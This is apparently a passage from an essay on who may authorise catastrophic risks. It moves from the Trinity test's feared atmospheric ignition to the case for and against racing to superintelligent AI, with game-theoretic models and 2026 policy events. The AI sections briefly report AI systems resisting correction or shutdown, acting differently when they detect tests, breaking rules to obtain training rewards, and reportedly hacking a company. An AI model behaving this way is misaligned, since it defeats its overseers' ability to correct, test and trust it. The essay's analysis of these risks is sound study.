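Dahl knew that most citizens were badly informed about nuclear weapons. He suggested choosing groups of citizens at random and giving them time and expert help to study a single issue. Such a group could even work in secret, since the Manhattan Project gave security clearances to thousands of machinists and typists. But a secret group can't explain itself to the public it represents, so people would have to trust it much as they trust the experts.

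In *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, Elaine Scarry (2014) objects more to the power of presidents than to that of experts. She argues that a weapon that lets one person kill many millions is incompatible with democracy, however that person came to office. In her account, the American constitution checks war in two ways. Congress has to declare it, which forces somebody to give reasons in public. The people then have to fight it, so a government has to stop if its soldiers refuse to serve. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president can launch them without asking Congress and needs only a few officers to cooperate.

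The first brake was formally working in 1945, since Congress had declared war on Japan in December 1941. But when its members voted, nobody had yet thought of the risk to the atmosphere. Secrecy had disabled the second brake, because most people who built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were making and so couldn't refuse to make it.

Defenders of presidential control reply that a nuclear deterrent won't work if the president has to wait for a vote before using it. That is a reasonable point about retaliation, but there would be time for Congress to vote on a first strike or on building a new kind of weapon. Scarry wants to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether, but someone who doubts that this is possible can still accept her argument about who should be allowed to start a nuclear war.

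### Could a vote authorise the risk?

A US referendum on the Trinity test, had secrecy allowed one, would have been limited to a country of about 140 million people, or 6 per cent of those whom an ignited atmosphere would have killed. Most Black Americans in the South could not vote. Roosevelt won the 1944 election with 25.6 million votes, about 1 per cent of the world's population at the time.

Democracies do many things that affect foreigners without asking them, such as setting tariffs, but a tariff is not meant to decide whether foreigners live, and their own governments can respond to it. A better reply is that a state defending itself needs a justification, not authority over everyone it might harm. A woman who shoots at a kidnapper and might hit a passer-by needs a good enough reason, but she doesn't need everyone in the street to vote on it. This reply is correct, but it means that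 the Americans would have to justify the risk to the Swedish farmer without appealing to their referendum.

Future people are in a worse position, because no procedure could let them vote. On Kent's estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, people now alive are about one ten-millionth of those with a stake in human survival. Some governments have appointed officials to speak for later generations, as Wales did in 2016. Such an official would be useful in peacetime, but in 1942 would have faced the same dispute as everyone else about whether a Nazi victory or a tiny chance of extinction was worse for the future.

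Voters at home who oppose the test can also object, because a 51 per cent majority could risk the lives of the other 49 per cent. But democracies already impose such risks when they conscript soldiers. About one in forty of the Americans who served in the Second World War died, a risk roughly 8,000 times higher than Compton's limit of three in a million. If a majority may send a young man to war, it is hard to see why it may never expose him to the much smaller risk.

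Conscription, however, allows exemptions. American law let conscientious objectors refuse to fight, but nobody could opt out of the risk of igniting the atmosphere. At least that risk fell on every voter equally, so the majority was not protecting itself at the minority's expense. The complaint is much stronger when the danger falls on a few people, such as the Marshall Islanders downwind of Castle Bravo, who were under American administration but had no vote in American elections.

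A majority's decision also binds the losers partly because they can try to reverse it later. They can win the next election, repeal the law and dismiss the people responsible. A majority that votes to accept a risk of killing everyone also risks ending the losers' chance to reverse the decision. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes two legal scholars on a related point, that irreversible harm prevents learning by trial and error.

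But irreversibility doesn't always rule out such a decision, since every war causes irreversible deaths, and a permanent tyranny would also end the power to correct mistakes. It is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, and to wait when waiting would do little harm. In July 1945 the United States faced no danger of conquest, so holding off on the Trinity test would have left Americans free to change their minds.

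### Emergency powers and democratic causes

Many democracies let their governments take special powers in an emergency, and a defender of the Manhattan Project could say that voters had authorised it this way. Voters elected Roosevelt, Congress declared war, and both expected him to win the war without publishing his plans.

Congress can delegate a great deal, and it did not need to approve each bombing raid or each new tank. But delegation has limits. Someone who asks an agent to sell her house has not given him permission to gamble with it, even if she never told him not to. Members of Congress who voted money for "Expediting Production" did not agree to a chance of human extinction, and apparently neither did the few who knew about the bomb. Congress also can't delegate a right it doesn't have, so emergency powers over Americans give a president no authority over the people of other countries,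 such as Sweden.

Emergency powers are also meant to be temporary. The Roman republic, for example, appointed dictators for no more than six months. The Manhattan Project's secrecy was justified by the danger from Germany, which had ended before the Trinity test, but no law required anyone to consider whether the secrecy should end too.

Another reply is that democracies may run risks to stop tyrannies from winning, since a tyranny's victory would leave nobody with a vote. This is a serious argument, and it was strongest in 1942. But having a good cause doesn't mean the right people made the decision. The argument also applies less well to 1945, when the United States was fighting alongside Stalin and Japan had little chance of ending democracy in America.

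Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, counts democratic legitimacy among six common arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, and finds most of them badly flawed. He still thinks accountability matters, and his least bad nuclear state would be answerable to its people and so keen to avoid their annihilation. That should make a democracy careful about igniting the atmosphere, because its own voters would die too. Accountability protects foreigners much less when the danger falls mainly on them.

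### What people say when asked

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) tested how far the American public would go to protect foreign civilians. In a July 2015 survey, they asked people to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor. The president could march on Tehran, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the Iranian government into surrender. Different groups read different versions of the story.

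About 56 per cent of respondents preferred to use the nuclear bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 per cent did when it would kill two million. Raising the number of Iranian civilians killed for each American soldier saved from five to a hundred reduced support for the nuclear strike by only about eight percentage points. In a third version, ordinary bombs would kill the 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred the attack.

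In both nuclear versions, between 59 and 60 per cent of respondents said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. In the version with two million deaths, this means at least one respondent in ten would have approved of a strike they would not have chosen. Public approval after the event may show little more than loyalty to a president in wartime.

Later surveys partly support these results. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the version with ordinary bombs and added questions about the law and ethics of attacking civilians. Support for the attack fell among people prompted to think about those rules. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, surveyed the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found only limited aversion to using nuclear weapons in all four.

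People may answer questions about an imaginary war more carelessly because nothing depends on their answers. But American opinion in 1945 was even harsher. In a poll that autumn, nearly a quarter of Americans wished their country had dropped more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender.

These surveys are strong evidence against treating one country's voters as guardians of everybody else. They are much weaker evidence about how voters would treat a risk to themselves. A man who would kill two million Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers might still refuse a three-in-a-million chance of killing his own children. Kent thought it would be interesting to find out how people regard a risk of that size. Carpenter and Montgomery's result suggests that people's answers would depend on what they had just been asked to think about. This is a reason to prefer Dahl's small groups, who would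 have months to consider the question, to a quick poll.

### Limits and reviewers

Kent proposes that societies agree in advance on limits for catastrophic risks, and study whether a project can meet them well before it is ready to run. He thinks experts with no stake in the project should take part in the debate. If scientists wait until the machine is built to decide that its risk is acceptable, the public may reasonably suspect that they started from the conclusion. He doubts everyone will agree on a limit, but thinks policy should be based on the majority's view.

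A limit agreed in advance works better under wartime secrecy than any other safeguard. A parliament can debate the limit in public without mentioning a particular weapon, and designers can apply it in secret years later, much as American bomb designers apply the limits that Walske set in 1968. Compton, by contrast, apparently chose his limit himself, so nobody else could hold him to it or notice if he changed it.

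Somebody still has to decide in secret whether the project meets the limit, so the choice of reviewers matters. In Chicago, they included Lawrence and Oppenheimer, both committed to the bomb. Finding better reviewers would have been difficult but possible. Hundreds of American physicists were working on radar and already had security clearances. They wanted their country to win as much as anyone did, but their work did not depend on the bomb, and a few of them could have spent a month looking for flaws in Bethe's argument.

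### Judges and legislators

Johnson, a law professor, found that American government agencies largely judge the risks of their own experiments. When they regulate private companies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started the Brookhaven collider after one of its safety models showed that the chance of destroying the Earth was at most one in 10,000.

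Such a decision is hard to challenge in court. Citizens can sue the US federal government only where it has agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets them claim damages for negligence, but it excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, and damages can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act sets detailed rules for how agencies regulate other people, but almost none for dangers the agencies create themselves. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before large government laboratories were common.

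Johnson argues that agencies are likely to judge such risks badly, partly out of self-interest, and that politicians won't correct them because the dangers sound like science fiction. He wants judges to review these decisions without deferring to the agency. Compton thought a lawyer was in no position to judge a reactor, while Johnson thinks a generalist judge may have surprising advantages. Johnson's view is more convincing, at least in peacetime. A judge can ask who checked the physics, whether they had anything to gain, and what would happen if they were wrong, without having to redo the physics.

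Courts are much less useful during a war. People can't sue over a project they haven't heard of, and judges tend to defer to the military. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, although the people affected were citizens and the policy was public.

Legislators are better placed to decide, because a government can inform a few of them in private. Stimson and his colleagues briefed congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, and could have added in a couple of sentences that some scientists had worried it might ignite the atmosphere. After the war, the government backed a bill that would have given a new atomic commission sweeping powers. Groves, Bush and Conant said the powers were necessary, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained, according to Atomic Archive. Congress eventually passed a law in 1946 that set up a joint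 committee of its members and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

Members of such a committee can't consult their voters about a secret, and they may come to see themselves as the programme's champions, as Senator McMahon did when he pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Still, the committee puts the decision before people who, unlike Compton, can lose their seats over it.

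### Telling other states

Ord writes that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. He also describes the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for everyone because any one of them can act alone.

Suppose a test is too dangerous, and each of five governments independently has a one in five chance of wrongly believing it safe. If each decides for itself, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent. If they act only when a majority agrees, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Fermi accepted majority rule in March 1939, when he, Szilard and Teller met to discuss whether to publish their work on chain reactions. He wanted to publish, but the other two did not, so he gave way.

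Three colleagues could trust each other to vote honestly, but Stalin would have voted against an American bomb however safe it was, and he might have built one himself whatever the result. Neutral countries would have been fairer judges, but consulting them in 1943 would have revealed the bomb project. Full disclosure to other states is therefore the safeguard governments are least likely to keep during a war.

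Some outside scrutiny becomes possible as soon as the war is over. Before the Bikini tests of 1946, Bethe published a short explanation of why the explosions would not ignite the air or sea, and foreign physicists could check its outline without learning how to build a bomb. The United States also invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, to watch the tests. But the detailed calculation in LA-602 stayed secret into the 1970s, and in the early 2000s Kent found that the Los Alamos library had withdrawn public access to it.

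## What do these arguments imply for a race to superintelligent AI?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. Katzke and Futerman argued against this recommendation a month later in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

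People on both sides compare a race to superintelligent AI with the bomb project because in each case the developer hopes for a decisive advantage over a rival but risks a catastrophe for both. The feared catastrophe is a loss of control, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and resists attempts to correct it or switch it off. It wouldn't have to be hostile to cause harm. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. Like atmospheric ignition, loss of control is a side-effect risk, since no government wants it to happen.

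### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing. He expects countries with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over countries without it, and fears that a Chinese victory could bring a permanent tyranny. The race might also end suddenly, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better ones, which would do the research faster still. A lead of a few months might then become impossible to overcome.

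He argues that the danger of losing control is itself a reason to race. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to pause and work on safety at the critical moment, while a country with a rival close behind can't spare the time. He also thinks the leader could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two more arguments for the view they oppose. Safety researchers may need the most advanced AI systems, to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress in AI would also slow their work. And AI that did what people intended might cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delaying it would delay those benefits.

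The US government now describes AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan from this September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They complain that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would stay under control. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument for racing is the one worth answering, because he did address that problem.

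Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which racing makes sense. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead.

The answer changes if extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose Chinese dominance counts as 1 unit of harm and extinction as 10, a Chinese project would have the same 10 per cent chance of escaping control as an American one, and an American success would prevent the Chinese project. Building then has an expected harm of 10% × 10, or 1 unit. If China has a 20 per cent chance of building the machine when the United States holds back, holding back has an expected harm of 20% × (10% ×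 10 + 90% × 1), or 0.38 units. The United States should therefore hold back unless it thinks that China's chance of building the machine is above about 53 per cent.

### What would the winner get?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this advantage makes the race self-defeating.

If superintelligent AI would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it is finished, by sabotage, cyberattack or perhaps a limited strike on data centres. The United States could escape this danger if China didn't realise what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. None of these helps the case for racing. If China doesn't realise what is at stake, it isn't racing. Secrecy would be hard because the project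 would need enormous data centres. If China expects to win, the race is close, and the United States has no lead that would let it slow down for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American system, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, but it may overstate the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They worry more about the period after one side's systems have visibly begun to improve themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would then be especially dangerous.

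Katzke and Futerman's argument about control is stronger. They argue that the more decisive a system's military advantage would be, the more dangerous the system is to build. A decisive system would have to outclass every other country's AI and army, which suggests a sudden jump in ability. That would leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's.

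Even a system that stayed under control could destroy what the race was meant to protect. A company, a project leader or a branch of the security services that controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race would gain a decisive military advantage. AI that is one generation ahead would not guarantee victory, though AI that is many generations ahead might. A long lead would be difficult to keep, because rivals can steal models. On a five-level security scale, where only the highest level can stop the most determined attack by a powerful state, they put AI companies at two or three in 2025, though the companies have been improving. The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a lead may not be decisive, since four years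 of American monopoly did not stop the Soviets from blockading Berlin.

These two criticisms start from opposite assumptions, but together they make racing hard to defend. The race is extremely dangerous if the advantage would be decisive, and there is much less to gain by winning if it wouldn't be. Neither criticism applies to someone who only wants the United States to stay generally ahead in technology, but that goal doesn't require a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

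Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that making AI do what its owners intend would remove only one of several dangers. The owners might use the AI to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop them. Competition might also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines until they could no longer take back control. And racing makes safety research less useful, because finding that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody is willing to stop.

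Rendall and colleagues sum up the case against racing as three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control. They add that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence well before superintelligence arrives. It might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overrate their own strength and expect to win a war.

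### What will the rival do?

People who think a race is inevitable usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows how good each outcome is for one state. The scales are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

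| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. So they think an agreement could work even if inspectors might miss some cheating. But they assume that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, and a government that trusts its engineers and wants to dominate the world would disagree.

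Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers don't quite support their conclusion against racing. On those numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so any chance that the rival will race favours racing. They warn against reading much into the exact figures. Their case also depends on their further claims that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, that cooperation has benefits of its own, and that a state can influence whether its rival races.

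The evidence that China is racing is thin. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. They also point out that the US government has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an arms race. But in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions are weaker evidence than a government programme, but the Chinese government could start to race, especially if it concludes that the Americans are racing. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated a German bomb project that had stalled. That mistake could not make Hitler any more hostile, whereas overestimating China's efforts could provoke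 it to race.

An agreement on superintelligence might be easier to check than one on atomic weapons would have been in 1946, because satellites can detect giant data centres. But this may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban on large projects might only delay it.

These arguments suggest that states could share safety research even if they agree on nothing else, because no state would gain from a rival losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

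### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out when two selfish states would both stop. Their model builds on the 2013 model of races, but lets a catastrophe be worse than defeat. It works as follows:

- Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state finishes first, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state finishes first, there is none.
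- Pausing slows a state down, so it is less likely to finish first against a rival that races.
- A safe victory is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.
- A catastrophe costs both states *C*.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and luck plays only a small part. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one races instead, its chance of finishing first rises to 82 per cent, made up of a 70 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing stops being attractive once *C* is above about 1.6.

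If the rival is already racing, pausing achieves much less. It lowers the total chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, and cuts the state's own chance of finishing first from 50 to 18 per cent. Pausing is then worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

These figures are easier to understand as a comparison of how much worse defeat and catastrophe are than victory, and the break-even formula depends on the same comparison. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If *C* is 9, defeat is 1 unit worse than victory and catastrophe is 10 units worse, so defeat is a tenth as bad as catastrophe.

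| How bad defeat is, compared with catastrophe | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|
| More than 39% as bad | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Between 10% and 39% as bad | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Less than 10% as bad | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A moratorium is therefore stable in the bottom two rows, though in the middle row the states have to trust each other. It is easier to reach if the winner's advantage is smaller or the race's outcome is more uncertain.

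Getting both states to pause is harder if one is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms, and *C* is 2. The leader should pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the other state should race, because racing raises its chance of finishing first from 12 to 38 per cent. Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to work on safety has the same problem, because a leader that slows down gives its rival a reason to speed up.

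The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours moratoriums. If a pause slowed a state down just as much but left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, two equal states would both pause only if defeat were less than about 27 per cent as bad as catastrophe, instead of 39 per cent. The model also ends when one state succeeds, but the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps more recklessly.

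Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their main evidence is expert statements, polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the US government committed to winning the race. Two of the paper's seven contributors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. This affiliation is a reason for caution about their reading of the political trend, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. The papers against racing are also not fully independent of each other, since Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the four discussed here.

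### Is the risk small at all?

The figure of 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which asked about different outcomes and produced a wide range of estimates. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. An older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

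Individual opinions vary much more widely. Some experts dismiss the danger, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All these survey answers predate the AI systems of 2026, so experts' current estimates may be higher or lower.

Even the 5 per cent figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. With just over eight billion people alive, a risk that high means more than 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. If a project added a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe but cut the chance of defeat by 50 percentage points, for example, it would be worthwhile under the break-even formula only if defeat were at least a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Most of the puzzles about tiny probabilities don't arise at this level, because nobody has proposed ignoring a risk of one in twenty.

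A supporter of racing can reply that only the added risk counts, and that the rival would create much of the risk anyway. This is a fair point if the rival is racing. But racing also increases the risk, because it leaves less time for precautions. In the Manhattan Project, haste could not change whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although it did make the physicists more likely to get the answer wrong.

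The bigger difference is that physicists could calculate whether air would burn, and others could check their work, whereas there is no accepted calculation of whether people could control a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can get decisive evidence until capable enough systems exist, and most current methods of controlling AI may work only up to a certain level of ability. The survey figures are therefore educated guesses, even when many of them are averaged.

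Experiments are less useful for judging the safety of AI than they were for nuclear bombs. One safe test was good evidence about later bombs of the same kind, but each new AI system is more capable than the last, so the safety of one is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

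With AI, unlike with nitrogen, there is already some direct evidence of trouble. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to get the rewards used in their training. They cite reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. This shows that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within the limits set for them, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

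At Los Alamos, the physicists closest to the calculation were the least concerned. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An outsider in 1945 could reasonably have deferred to Bethe, but today's experts offer no such reassuring consensus.

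### Who sets the pace?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to let in outside evaluators and coordinate their speed, and governments to cooperate across borders. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump answered two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and that his allies consider the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

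In 1945 the government wanted the bomb, and a few scientists asked it to hold back. Now the heads of the AI projects are asking for limits, and the president is refusing them. The companies' requests don't prove that the danger is real, because rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, and talk of dangerous power makes a product sound impressive. We can't tell from the companies' motives how large the risk is.

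Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing, that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its security is not good enough by January.

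The delay is a real sacrifice, and a modest example of using a lead to improve safety. But Amodei's company chose the standard and will decide whether the standard has been met, much as Compton apparently chose his own limit. Because the company sets the standard itself, it can also change it when a competitor catches up.

Amodei seems to agree that this is unsatisfactory, since he wants Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, which is close to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that alignment alone is not enough. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested tracking how well models predict text during training.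 Other companies could report the same number, but nobody knows which value would be dangerous.

Amodei also supports three bills to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. This fits his earlier view, which Katzke and Futerman quote, that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Slowing China down might give American companies time to be careful, but it might also convince China that it is in a race and make an agreement harder to reach.

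American voters have had some influence. In polling published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterms have made safety legislation more likely. But voters also had many other issues in mind, and Congress has not yet passed such a law. Even if it does, about 96 per cent of the people at risk will have had no vote, because they live outside the United States.

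Political institutions may be too slow to respond, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, describes them as slow. Their slowness matters more when nobody can tell in advance which step will be decisive. The Trinity test had a date, and somebody could have called it off until that morning, but superintelligence might arrive through a series of training runs, none of which looked decisive beforehand. Two of Amodei's proposals would create set points at which to consider stopping. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successor.
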